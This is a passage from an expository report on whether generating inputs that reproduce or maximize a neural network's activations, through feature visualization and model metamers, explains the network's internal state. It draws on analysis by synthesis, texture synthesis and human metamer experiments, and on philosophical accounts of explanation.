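# Does Generating an Input That Reproduces a Model's Internal State Explain That State?

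## Background: reproducing a model's internal state with a generated input

A generated input is an image, a sound or a text that a computer program builds so that a neural network reaches a chosen internal state. Researchers use generated inputs to study trained networks because a network's inner workings are the result of training and not of design by hand. They choose some activity in the middle of the network, search for an input that produces it, and examine that input for clues to what the activity represents. Much of this work studies networks that classify images. Researchers have also used the method on networks that recognize spoken words, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs.

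Specialists disagree about how much it shows when a generated input reproduces a model's internal state. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, considered generating images for single parts of a network to be among the most promising ways to make networks interpretable. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, concluded that such images do not explain how networks process natural ones. The disagreement also matters outside research because some authors have proposed using these images to audit models, and auditors have to know what the images are evidence for.

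### Layers, units and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel and the last holds a score for every category, such as "feather" or "airplane". The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer combines numbers from earlier in the calculation into a new list. Its weights determine how it combines them, and these are numbers that change during training and stay fixed afterwards.

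A unit is one of the parts of a layer that produce those new numbers. The simplest unit is a single neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In image networks a unit is often a channel, which repeats one small calculation at every position in the image. A unit can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Researchers disagree about which of these is best to study. Many who work on language models have moved from neurons to directions, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one common type of neuron gives descriptions as compact as those based on directions.

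An activation is the number that a unit outputs for a given input, and the internal state is the list of activations at a chosen layer. The internal state therefore depends on both the input and the layer, so the same photograph produces quite different states near the start and end of the network. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language model in the same terms, as a system that turns words into long lists of numbers and then produces words from them.

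A researcher with a copy of the network can easily print every weight and activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that this gives a complete description of the network and its computations, yet nobody they know feels they grasp how the processing works. The difficulty is in working out what the numbers mean. Generating an input is an attempt to turn some of them back into something a person can look at, listen to or read.

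### How the search runs

The usual search begins with random noise. The program feeds the noise to the network and compares the activations at the chosen layer with the target. It then calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would bring the activations closer to the target, adjusts all the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the new image. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the noise has usually become an image whose activations are close to the target.

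Training works by the same arithmetic with the roles exchanged. During training the images stay fixed and the weights change; during the search, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) puts the contrast, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. When the aim is to raise the activation f(x) that a unit gives for an input x, one round of the search is

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where ∂f/∂x lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The method finds a local peak, an input that no small change improves, and a higher peak may exist elsewhere. Two runs from different noise can end at different images.

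For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness p on the left and q on the right, each between 0 and 1, and a unit outputs 3p − q, or zero if that is negative. A grey image with p = q = 0.5 gives an activation of 1. Brightening the left pixel raises the activation three times as fast as brightening the right pixel lowers it, so a step of size 0.1 raises p by 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers q by 0.1 to 0.4, which gives an activation of 2. After a few more steps, both pixels reach the limits of their range, with the left white, the right black and an activation of 3.

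### Maximizing one unit and matching a whole state

The following two tasks differ and yield different evidence, though writers often call both "visualizing" what a network has learned.

The two-pixel search was an example of maximizing, in which the researcher chooses one unit and searches for the input that makes its activation as high as possible. This technique is called feature visualization or activation maximization. It needs no original image, and it has no natural stopping point because there is no target value to reach. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the resulting images usually activate a unit much more strongly than natural images do. The search does not control the activations of the other units in the layer.

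Matching starts from an original. The researcher runs a real photograph through the network, records the state at some layer, puts the photograph away and searches for an image that gives the same state. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wrote this down as a search for the image x that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

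‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here Φ₀ is the recorded state and Φ(x) is the state that the candidate image x produces. The first term measures the distance between them. The second term penalizes candidates that do not look like natural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is an example of a prior, meaning anything the generating method itself adds to make its outputs look natural.

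A generated input can reproduce an activation exactly and still differ from the original input. In the two-pixel case, the grey image gave an activation of 1. A search for that same value, starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, ends near p = 0.39 and q = 0.17. The resulting image is darker than the original and its two pixels differ in brightness, but the unit's output is exactly the same. Such an input is called a metamer. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), following earlier work, defines a model metamer as an input that gives the same activation as a reference image at a specified layer but differs from it in content.

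Matching and maximizing are easy to confuse because the same program can do both. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that replacing the distance term with the response of selected neurons turns a matching search into a maximizing one. Researchers use maximizing to find what strongly activates one unit, but they use matching to find how much the layer as a whole still records about an original image and which differences between images it has dropped. Strictly, only matching reproduces an internal state, because a maximized image produces one extreme activation inside a state that may never have occurred before.

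### What a successful search might support

If the search finds an image that reaches the target, the researcher could make three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before.

The modest claim, which this report calls the production claim, is that this input can cause this state. Anyone can check it by running the network on the generated image and reading the activations, and in an artificial network this check is close to conclusive. But it doesn't show whether the inputs the network receives in ordinary use produce the state in the same way, or at all.

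A researcher who sees fur in the image and concludes that the unit detects fur is making a further claim, the content claim, that the state represents what the input shows. This claim depends on a person's reading of the image and on the assumption that other inputs with the same effect show the same thing. The two-pixel metamers show how that assumption can fail, since nothing visible in the plain grey image distinguishes it as the "real" content of an activation of 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore look for several reconstructions of each state, because features common to all of them are better evidence of content than features that appear in only one.

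The mechanism claim is that we know how the network computes the state from its input and how later layers use it. A mechanism here means the parts of a system, what they do, and how they are organized to produce a phenomenon. The generated image provides very little of this information. In the two-pixel case, the search for the highest activation ended with white on the left and black on the right. It would also have ended there if the unit had computed p − q or p multiplied by (1 − q), so three different calculations have the same best input. The image also doesn't show where the unit's output goes. Later layers might use it to decide between two categories or might multiply it by zero.

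Several authors have emphasized this second half, how the rest of the network uses a unit. The subtitle of Lehky and Sejnowski's *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988) attributes neural function to both "receptive and projective fields", roughly the inputs a neuron responds to and the places where its output has an effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides a component's role into what causes it to activate and what it does downstream, and lists generating inputs among the methods for studying causes. Researchers use other methods to find the algorithm itself, and *Zoom In* (2020) recommends studying the connections between neurons.

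Most people who ask for an explanation of a state mean the mechanism claim. Researchers use the word the same way, at least in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which defines an explanation as having to trace causes through the real parts of the model. Much of the disagreement about generated inputs arises because people present or interpret evidence for the production claim as evidence for the mechanism claim.

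### Reasons for answering yes and for answering no

The best argument that reproducing a state explains it is that anyone who can produce the state at will knows something about its causes. Collecting photographs does not give the same knowledge. Suppose a unit responds to every picture of a boat in a collection. It may be responding to hulls or to the water around them, and if every boat is afloat, we cannot tell which from the pictures. A search that starts from noise should add water only if water raises the activation. Olah and colleagues' main argument for generating images is that the search separates the things that cause a behaviour from those that merely accompany the causes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats this argument almost unchanged.

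The argument draws on an old idea that understanding something requires being able to make it. The physicist Richard Feynman left a version of this on his last blackboard, which Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* quotes: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The philosopher Dretske (2000) defends a similar principle in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*.

Both sentences make the ability to create something a condition of understanding it, but neither implies that this ability is enough for understanding. Dretske rejects that idea outright. His son once put together a television set from a kit by following the manual and still had no idea how television worked. The best reason for answering no is that a recipe for producing a thing may not reveal how it works.

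The objection is especially strong for generated inputs because the method is so general. The update rule given above works on any network whose derivatives a computer can calculate. A researcher who knows nothing about what a network does can use the rule to generate an image that strongly activates a unit, so success doesn't require understanding the network. The researcher also didn't build the mechanism that turns the image into a state, since the network already existed. Lillicrap and Kording describe a similar gap in how networks are made, where people understand the short program that trains a network far better than they understand the trained network.

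Generating such inputs can still be useful. Neuroscientist James DiCarlo's group used an artificial network to design images that drive chosen neurons in animals' brains. He told MIT News, in *Putting vision models to the test*, that such a model is useful whether or not anyone understands how it works. Aaron Batista, a bioengineer outside the group, called the same result perhaps the strongest validation so far of using artificial networks to understand real ones. Control is enough to support DiCarlo's claim, but Batista's also needs an argument connecting control to understanding. Olah and colleagues grant that feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and recommend it as one building block among several.

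### The order of the judgement

It is therefore useful to ask which claim a particular result supports and what further evidence would support a stronger one. The older idea of analysis by synthesis helps here because it shows what people hoped to learn about a thing by producing it. Judging a result starts with choosing a standard, since a result may show that an input can control the model's internal state without showing the mechanism behind that state.

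The generated input comes next, with a record of what the method added to it, so that nobody credits the network with something the prior supplied. Searching for other inputs that produce the same state tests the content claim, as does checking that the network processes the generated input the way it processes ordinary ones. If the input still looks informative after these tests, it should help people predict what the network will do with inputs they have not seen. It should also yield a specific claim that people can test with an intervention, which changes one thing in the input or the network and keeps everything else fixed.

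Descriptions in words need separate treatment because the original network never receives them as input. A program such as the one Anthropic built writes a text about a state, and a second program tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. These checks should come before asking what this kind of evidence can settle about a model's alignment, that is, about whether its aims and conduct are the ones people intended.

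## What analysis by synthesis was meant to show

Analysis by synthesis is a way of interpreting a signal by working out what could have produced it. A computer program (or, in some theories, a brain) guesses the causes, generates the signal they would produce, compares it with the signal it received, and revises the guess until the two agree. Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens of MIT proposed it as a model of speech recognition in 1959, and later researchers applied it to vision. In this tradition, reproducing a signal helps to explain it, but the reasons apply only partly to neural networks.

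### Recognizing speech by generating it

Linguists describe an utterance as a sequence of phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. Halle argued in *Speech Sounds and Sequences* that a listener cannot always recover the phonemes by cutting the sound into segments and identifying each one, because the tongue and lips take time to move. A fast speaker may start moving towards the position for the next phoneme before reaching the current one, so the sound has no boundary at which to cut.

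Halle built up his alternative in stages, starting with a machine that stores a recording of every utterance and looks for the one closest to the incoming sound. That store would be impossibly large. The machine could instead store the rules by which speakers turn phonemes into movements and then into sound, and generate a sound for every possible sequence of phonemes. This would take little memory but far too much time. Halle therefore added a rough preliminary analysis that rules out most sequences. The machine generates a sound for each remaining sequence, compares it with the incoming sound, and prints the phonemes that gave the closest match. Halle and Stevens (1962), in *Speech recognition*, described the same kind of recognizer as a research program.

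Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, got a version working on a computer for vowels and some consonants. Their generator followed the accepted theory of how people produce speech, which gives the strength of the sound at each frequency as a product:

P = S × T × R

Here S is the strength of the source, such as the buzz of the vocal folds, T is the effect of the throat and mouth, and R is the effect of the sound spreading out from the lips. For an ordinary vowel, a short list of resonances is enough to fix T. The analysis then runs as follows:

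1. The computer stores the strength of the recorded speech in 36 frequency bands.
2. The experimenter, or in another version a program, proposes a set of resonances.
3. The computer calculates the strengths that these resonances would give in the same 36 bands.
4. It measures the difference between the calculated and recorded strengths.
5. The experimenter or program adjusts the resonances and returns to step 3, stopping when the difference is as small as possible.

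Suppose the trial resonances are at 500 and 1,500 hertz, and the second peak in the calculated sound is at a lower frequency than in the recording. Moving the second resonance to 1,800 hertz might make the peaks match. The computer would then report 500 and 1,800 hertz. Those two numbers, together with the theory that connects them to the sound, explain the vowel. The synthetic sound is only a check on them, and nobody needs it afterwards because the recording already exists.

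A close match would be poor evidence for the resonances if the generator could imitate any signal. Bell and colleagues therefore required a generator that can produce "all and only" the signals under analysis, and they took its rules from acoustics, where the rules had independent support. Halle also claimed that human listeners use the same loop, but he had weaker evidence for this. He argued mainly from economy, finding it hard to believe that language would need separate rules for speaking and hearing.

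Halle also recognized that several causes can match equally well. "Balm" and "bomb" sound the same in many American dialects, so his machine would print both phoneme sequences. He considered this a strength of the model, since a listener without context can't decide between them either.

### Guessing the causes of an image

Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) extended analysis by synthesis from speech to perception in general. The mathematician Ulf Grenander's pattern theory supplied a general mathematics for describing patterns by the elements and rules that generate them. Yuille and Kersten, in *Vision as Bayesian inference* (2006), brought the two lines together in an account of how a person or a computer could interpret a photograph. If I is the image and W is a description of a scene, such as "a face on the left and some text on the right", the aim is to find the description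 with the highest probability given the image:

P(W | I) ∝ P(I | W) × P(W)

The term P(I | W) measures how well the described scene would reproduce the image, and P(W) is how common such scenes are. Both terms are necessary. Suppose an image shows a letter B with a black bar across it. A whole B behind a bar would produce this image, and so would several loose fragments that line up by chance along the edges of the bar. The two descriptions reproduce the image equally well, so P(I | W) rules out other scenes but doesn't distinguish between these two. P(W) does. If whole letters behind bars were a thousand times as common as fragments aligned in this way (an invented figure), the whole letter would be a thousand times as probable.

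No program can try every possible scene, so Yuille and Kersten use quick cues to propose candidates. In one example, a face detector picks out a patch of tree bark in a photograph as a possible face. The program then compares the photograph with what its model of faces would generate, and rejects the face because a model of tree trunks accounts for the bark better.

They also let the program accept a proposal without generating anything when the cues were clear enough. Even then, the output was a description of the scene, so the explanation can't lie in the regenerated image. They suggested that the loop might correspond to the forward and backward pathways in the visual cortex, though in 2006 they considered testing the details impractical.

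### Running the search in the other direction

Searching for an input that reproduces a network's internal state is much like the analysis-by-synthesis loop. The image the search finds does cause the state, so it is somewhat fair to say that the search has recovered a cause.

The vowel analysis reduces a signal to a few numbers whose meaning the theory supplies. The network search instead starts with an internal state and produces a signal, such as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers. The researcher still has to work out which properties of that signal matter to the network.

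The researcher also knows much less about the calculation that the search inverts. Bell and colleagues understood how resonances produce a vowel before they began, whereas in a trained network, the calculation from image to state is what researchers want to understand. A search over pixels also fails the requirement of "all and only", because it can produce images unlike anything the network normally receives. Adding a prior helps, but it is a prior over photographs, while Yuille and Kersten's P(W) is a prior over possible explanations.

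The production claim, that this input can cause this state, is the main part of the old argument that still holds. Halle's treatment of equal matches also still applies. If several images give the same state, a researcher should report all of them as possible readings. To regain more of the argument's original strength, a researcher has to start with a short hypothesis about what the state records and generate inputs from that hypothesis alone. Vision scientists have done this with textures for decades.

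### Textures as tests of a hypothesis

A texture is an area of an image that looks much the same throughout, such as gravel, grass or fur. People recognize gravel without noticing the position of each stone, so perhaps they see only some summary of it. Béla Julesz, a vision scientist at Bell Laboratories, conjectured that this summary contains only statistics about pairs of points. For black and white patterns, these statistics are how often two points a certain distance and direction apart are both black, both white or different. If he was right, people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance when all their pair statistics match.

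Julesz and his colleagues disproved it themselves in the 1970s by constructing textures that agree in these statistics but look obviously different. Anyone can make one such pair with a coin. In the first texture, each square of a grid gets its own toss and is black if the coin lands heads. In the second, each row and each column gets one toss, and a square is black if the tosses for its row and column agree. In both grids, any two squares are both black a quarter of the time, and the statistics for three squares also agree. Yet the first texture looks like formless speckle and the second like a plaid, because each row of the second is either a copy of the top row or its negative.

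The plaid refutes the conjecture because the pair statistics match but the appearance differs, so something outside the list must affect what people see. A pair of textures that looked alike would have supported the conjecture by showing that people did not notice whatever else differed. That support would apply only to the textures and viewing conditions tested, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to show that the list is incomplete.

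Computers later made it possible to run the same test on photographs. Heeger and Bergen (1995), in *Pyramid-Based Texture Analysis/Synthesis*, took their statistics from a model of human texture perception. The model passes an image through filters that respond to edges and stripes of different sizes and orientations, and counts how often each strength of response occurs. Their program starts from random noise and adjusts it until the counts for pixel values and filter responses match those of a sample texture.

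These counts do not record which responses occur together. In 2000 Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli added correlations between filter responses at neighbouring positions, orientations and sizes. Correlations between positions capture repetition, for example, and correlations between sizes help capture sharp edges. When they removed groups of statistics, the program failed to reproduce some textures, which is evidence that those groups were necessary.

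A match means little unless the synthetic image is as random as the statistics allow. Otherwise it may look right because the method has kept something that isn't on the list of statistics. In the extreme case, a program could return the original photograph and pass. The program must also have succeeded in matching the statistics, since a mismatch caused by an unfinished search isn't evidence against the hypothesis. The list should be short, because a list of every pixel is sufficient for any image and explains nothing about perception.

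### Metamers of human vision

Metamers are familiar from colour vision. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to a pure yellow light because both have the same effect on each of the eye's three kinds of cone cell. Researchers predicted this loss of information from colour-matching experiments a century before physiologists confirmed how it happens.

Jeremy Freeman and Simoncelli looked for a similar loss further along the visual system in *Metamers of the ventral stream* (2011). They proposed that the brain averages statistics like Portilla and Simoncelli's over patches of the visual field, and that these patches grow with distance from the centre of gaze. They called the ratio of a patch's diameter to this distance its scaling. With a scaling of 0.5, a patch 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 5 degrees wide.

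If the model's patches are no larger than the brain's, two images with the same statistics in every patch should look the same. If the patches are larger, the model loses details that the brain keeps, and people should notice the difference. The largest scaling at which people can't tell the images apart is therefore an estimate of the brain's scaling.

Freeman and Simoncelli generated images from four photographs at six scalings. The images closely resembled the photographs near the centre of gaze but were badly scrambled towards the edges, where a woman's face blended into the spray of a fountain. Four observers each completed 1,152 trials. In each trial, the observer saw two generated images for 200 milliseconds each, then saw one of them again and judged whether it was the first or the second. Guessing would give 50% correct.

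Observers began to do better than chance at an average scaling of 0.48. Pooled results from ten physiological datasets from primates gave scalings of 0.21 for neurons in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 0.46 in V2 and 0.84 in V4, so the observers' estimate was closest to the figure for V2. With a simpler model of V1, the observers' estimate was 0.26, close to the figure for V1 neurons. When observers had twice as long to look, or an arrow directed their attention to the largest difference, they generally answered more accurately, but the estimated scaling did not change significantly.

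The model also predicted performance in a separate task. People find it hard to identify a letter away from the centre of gaze when other letters surround it, an effect called crowding. Freeman and Simoncelli measured how often five observers could identify the middle of three such letters. They generated images from the letters and let the observers look straight at them. At a scaling of 0.5, the observers identified about as many letters as they had in the original task. They did better at 0.4 and worse at 0.6. This is good evidence that the statistics capture much of the information people can use away from the centre of gaze.

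### Comparing the images with the original

The observers in the main experiment compared generated images only with each other and never saw the photographs. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that two generated images can look alike even when the model has lost nearly all the information in the original scene. Two samples of random noise with the average brightness and contrast of a street scene are hard to tell apart, and neither looks like a street. *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited* likewise treats a match with a real scene as the strong test of a proposed representation.

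Wallis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 photographs and eight observers. Half the photographs contained mainly scene-like structure such as buildings, faces and text, and half contained mainly texture such as grass and gravel. The observers saw three images one after another and picked the odd one out, so guessing would give 33% correct. The largest scalings at which observers could not tell the images apart were as follows.

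| Comparison | Scene-like photographs | Texture-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two generated images | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Generated image and original | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Observers who compared generated images with the originals performed well above chance at a scaling of 0.5, for photographs of both scenes and textures. The difference between the two was clear in this comparison, but the evidence for it was weak when both images were generated.

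The program had matched the statistics less closely for scenes than for textures, so the difference might have come from incomplete searches. Wallis and colleagues checked this by leaving out the four photographs with the poorest matches, all of them scenes. The difference remained, with new estimates of 0.24 and 0.36.

The lowest estimates matter more than the averages. If the brain averages over patches of fixed size whatever the image contains, a single scaling has to work for every photograph, so it must be small enough for a shop sign even if a larger one works for gravel. Observers could easily distinguish two of the scenes from their generated versions even at 0.25, the smallest scaling the program could handle. Wallis and colleagues concluded that the true scaling must be at least as small as in V1. They doubted that an experiment at such a scaling could reveal much about what the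 brain discards, because the generated images stay very close to the originals.

In a second experiment, which tested the effect of content more directly, Wallis and colleagues replaced a circular region of a photograph with a synthetic texture, always centred six degrees from where the observer was looking. When the region contained material such as grass, four observers performed close to chance even with circles almost five degrees in radius. When it contained objects or borders, they readily detected all but the smallest circles. If the brain turned everything in this part of the visual field into texture, the content would not have made such a difference.

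These results refute only the claim that Freeman and Simoncelli's statistics, averaged over patches of the size found in V2, are enough to reproduce how natural scenes look. Wallis and colleagues accept that such summaries still help to explain how well people perform tasks away from the centre of gaze, and they cite later recordings in which texture-like features distinguished V2 neurons from V1 neurons. A different set of statistics might also work at the larger scaling. Wallis and colleagues tried one taken from an image-recognition network, which failed in the same way, and they suspect that a better model would have to group parts of an image into objects.

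The dispute also matters when researchers generate several images for one internal state of a network and look for what the images have in common. The shared features may come from the generating method, just as two samples of noise resemble each other because both are noise. Comparing the images with the original, if there is one, helps detect this.

Even if a model passed the comparison with photographs, we still wouldn't know whether it had the right mechanism. For example, in colour matching, suppose the three kinds of cone give responses a, b and c to a light. A rival theory with responses a + b, b and c would predict the same metamers, because two lights that match on one set of three numbers must also match on the other. Freeman and Simoncelli likewise concluded about their own experiment that even if the information is lost in V2, individual V2 neurons do not necessarily compute the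 correlations in the model.

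## Choosing the standard an explanation must meet

Whether evidence like Freeman and Simoncelli's explains anything depends on the standard an explanation must meet. Philosophers of science disagree about that standard, and a generated input can do well by one and badly by another. Anyone judging such evidence should choose the standard before looking at the images, because a striking image makes it tempting to pick a standard that the image meets.

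To compare the standards, suppose a researcher picks a channel halfway through an image classifier and generates an image that maximizes its activation. The image shows a dog's head, with a snout, two dark eyes and some fur, against a greenish background. The same channel responds strongly to a photograph of a spaniel, and the researcher wants to know why. The obvious answer is that the channel detects dogs' heads.

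Suppose that some earlier units respond to snouts and others to eyes, with activations s and e between 0 and 1. The channel might combine them by a strict rule or a lenient one:

- strict: s + e − 1, or zero if that is negative
- lenient: s + e

Both rules give their highest activation when the snout and eyes are fully present, so the search could produce the same dog's head under either rule. But if a ball hides the spaniel's snout, so that s = 0 and e = 1, the strict rule gives 0 and the lenient rule gives 1.

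### Parts, activities and organization

In an influential 2000 account, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they lead from starting conditions to a finishing condition. On this account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a paper on explainable AI, applies this to image classifiers. The entities include neurons, filters and groups of connected neurons, and the activities are the calculations they perform. The process starts when a trained network receives an image and finishes when it outputs a probability for each category.

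A mechanistic explanation of the channel's response to the spaniel would identify the snout and eye units, give the weights that connect them to the channel, and show whether the channel combines the units' outputs by the strict rule or the lenient one. To also explain the network's final label, it would have to trace the channel's output through the later layers.

The generated image is an input that produces the phenomenon, and it gives some ideas about which parts to look for. Rabiza accordingly lists activation maximization among the techniques that help with decomposition, the division of a system's task into smaller tasks. But he grants that visual methods may not give complete mechanistic explanations by themselves. Craver argued in 2007 that a complete explanation has no gaps or placeholders. An account with gaps is only a sketch of a mechanism, and Craver warned that words such as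 "encode" and "represent" can hide the gaps. The word "detects" hides a gap in the researcher's answer, because it names the channel's job without describing how the channel does it.

Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this idea into a test for models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. Under their test, a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables plausibly correspond to causal relations between those things.

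An image has no variables, so the researcher would first have to turn it into a model. The simplest model predicts that activation rises with a photograph's resemblance to the generated image. Its one variable is resemblance, and it probably fails the test because no part of the network has to calculate it. The formula s + e − 1 would do much better if s and e were the outputs of units in the network and the channel combined them that way.

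A model can fail this test and still be accurate. Kaplan (2011) distinguishes models that explain a phenomenon from models that only describe or predict it well (*Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*). Kaplan counts as descriptions some standard formulas for the patterns of light that excite visual neurons. A generated image of what excites a channel is similar but less precise, because it shows one pattern and gives no rule for the others.

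Some philosophers think the mechanistic standard is too narrow. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, argues against two claims attributed there to Kaplan and Craver: that every explanatory model in this area must pass the mapping test, and that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. One reason for doubt is that very different circuits can do the same calculation. Neurons that process smell in flies and neurons in the visual cortex of mammals both seem to divide their responses by the activity of their neighbours. The wiring of one circuit wouldn't explain why both do this. Likewise, if ten networks all developed a dog's-head channel with different wiring, the best explanation might be that their training images contained many breeds of dog. The generated image wouldn't supply that explanation either.

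Another difficulty is that a neural network is a description of a calculation that many kinds of hardware could carry out. A strict reading of Craver's demand for completeness would require details of the computer chip. Rabiza accepts that an account without these details is a mechanism sketch, but considers it sufficient for most purposes because the chip rarely affects whether a classifier succeeds or fails.

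### What would happen if things had been different

In James Woodward's interventionist account (2003), which starts from experiments, X is a cause of Y if changing X, while leaving alone anything else that could affect Y, would change Y. An explanation shows how the outcome would differ under such changes, so we can use it to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

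One such question is what the activation would be if the spaniel photograph had the same eyes, fur and background but no visible snout. It would fall from 1 to 0 under the strict rule and from 2 to 1 under the lenient rule. The snout is a cause of the activation under both rules, but it is necessary for any response at all only under the strict rule.

In every round, the search that made the image did calculate how the channel's activation would change if any one pixel changed. However, these results concern single pixels and apply only close to the images that the search passed through. The snout, eyes and fur may all have appeared together as the noise turned into a dog's head, so comparing the first image with the last doesn't show what each contributed. The search also leaves open the other half of the question, which is how the network's label would change if the channel's activation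 were different.

Stefan Buijsman, whose 2022 account Rabiza discusses, applies Woodward's idea to AI and asks for generalizations that cover a range of cases. He also recommends abstract variables because they make an explanation more general and easier to follow. "Whether the snout is visible" is such a variable, and the researcher has to introduce it because the search works only with pixels.

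One problem with the interventionist standard is that a researcher can answer any what-if question about the network's responses by editing the photograph, running the network again and reading off the activation. They could do this thousands of times without understanding anything. An explanation's answers therefore have to follow from a pattern that a person can grasp and use.

Mechanists may also find the standard too easy to meet. "Hiding the snout lowers the activation" answers a what-if question but describes none of the steps between the pixels and the channel. A mechanist could accept it as a careful statement of what needs explaining. Rabiza argues that the two approaches fit together, because researchers who know the parts of a network can also work out what would happen if they removed or altered one.

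### Predicting what comes next

An older tradition ties explanation to prediction. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument whose premises include at least one general law. For example, if all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and someone heated this gas that way, then we should have expected it to expand. The law must not be true by accident. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) contrast the gas law with the statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. "Every photograph that strongly activates this channel shows a dog" might also be true by accident if the researcher had only a few photographs.

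Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to make predictions, though they do not require them to follow Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern. They distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to the data it was built to fit, from its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data that nobody had at the time. Suppose the researcher uses the dog's-head hypothesis to predict whether the channel will respond strongly to each of four new photographs, with 90% confidence in each prediction. If all four are right, the hypothesis assigned the results a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, compared with 0.06 for guessing by coin flip. If the only wrong prediction is for a photograph of a mop, to which the channel responds strongly, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07, which is barely higher than for the coin.

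The researcher could rescue the hypothesis by changing it to "dogs' heads and mops". To discourage such repairs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They give each explanation E the score

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise this score. Adding mops improves the fit but makes the hypothesis more complex, so the change is worthwhile only if the fit improves enough. Vague readings of an image, such as "something dog-like", are easy to stretch over whatever the channel turns out to do.

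By this standard, the image explains very little until someone states an interpretation of it in words. Even then, the interpretation was meant to fit the image, so a match between them counts towards accuracy, not fruitfulness. Only experiments can show whether seeing such images helps people predict a network's responses.

The main objection to making prediction the standard is that some good predictors explain nothing. Shark attacks and ice cream sales both rise in hot weather, so either helps to predict the other, but preventing the attacks wouldn't reduce the sales. Similarly, if every dog in the photographs wore a collar, "responds to collars" would predict the activations as well as "responds to dogs' heads". Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Successful prediction is still useful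 evidence, and a claim that predicts badly is doubtful whichever standard we use.

### Examples that draw attention to a property

A picture is not a statement, so it fits most of these accounts badly. Mann (2024) acknowledges this in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* and considers how pictures might still help people understand why a classifier puts certain images in a certain class. Mann relies on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of exemplification, in which an example has a property and also refers to it, and so makes it stand out. The standard case is a paint company's colour card. The card has a size and weight as well as a colour, but people who know how to use it look only at the colour.

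Viewers can misread an example by attending to the wrong property. A photograph of a robin also shows the branch it sits on, while a field guide drawing can leave out the branch and emphasize the red breast. Mann uses "samples" for examples that are easy to misread, like the photograph, and "exemplars" for those designed or chosen to prevent misreading, like the drawing. An exemplar helps people because it lets them judge new cases, as when someone who has studied the drawing picks out a robin in the garden.

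Mann rates feature visualization above the common alternatives of showing photographs from the dataset and highlighting the influential parts of one photograph. Generated images contain fewer irrelevant details and represent a whole class instead of a single picture. Mann considers them already close to exemplars. But a search with few constraints tends to produce several distorted, overlapping animals that are hard to relate to real ones. Strong constraints make the image look natural by adding details that may be irrelevant.

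The dog's head shows how hard it can be to tell which properties matter. The greenish background may be irrelevant, or the channel may respond partly to grass. The head also has to face some direction. If it faces left, the channel may respond more strongly to heads that face left or equally to heads that face any direction, and one image isn't enough to tell which. Mann discusses images for classes with names, such as "robin", but channels in the middle of a network have no names, so viewers have to supply the category themselves.

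Mann answers several objections to the idea that researchers could produce exemplars for modern classifiers:

- Networks may use properties too foreign for people to recognize, since tiny changes to a photograph can alter its label. Mann replies that people can sometimes predict the labels of such altered images when they choose from a short list. If the properties really are unintelligible, other kinds of explanation will probably fail too.
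- A network may have learned something abstract, such as "has a beak" regardless of the beak's position, which no picture can show. Mann replies that people routinely ignore the particular position of a beak in a drawing.
- Choosing a good example may require the understanding that the example is supposed to provide. Mann replies that an example can be a source of new understanding if a suitable procedure ensures that it represents its subject adequately.

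This last reply matters most for generated inputs. People can rely on a colour card because the company makes it to match the paint. Nothing similarly guarantees that the properties that push a channel to an extreme activation are the ones it responds to in photographs. Elgin's theory allows for misleading examples, such as a picture of a robin with a blue breast. Exemplification therefore describes how the dog's head could help us if the content claim were true, but gives us no reason to think it is.

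### Explanations that are false in places

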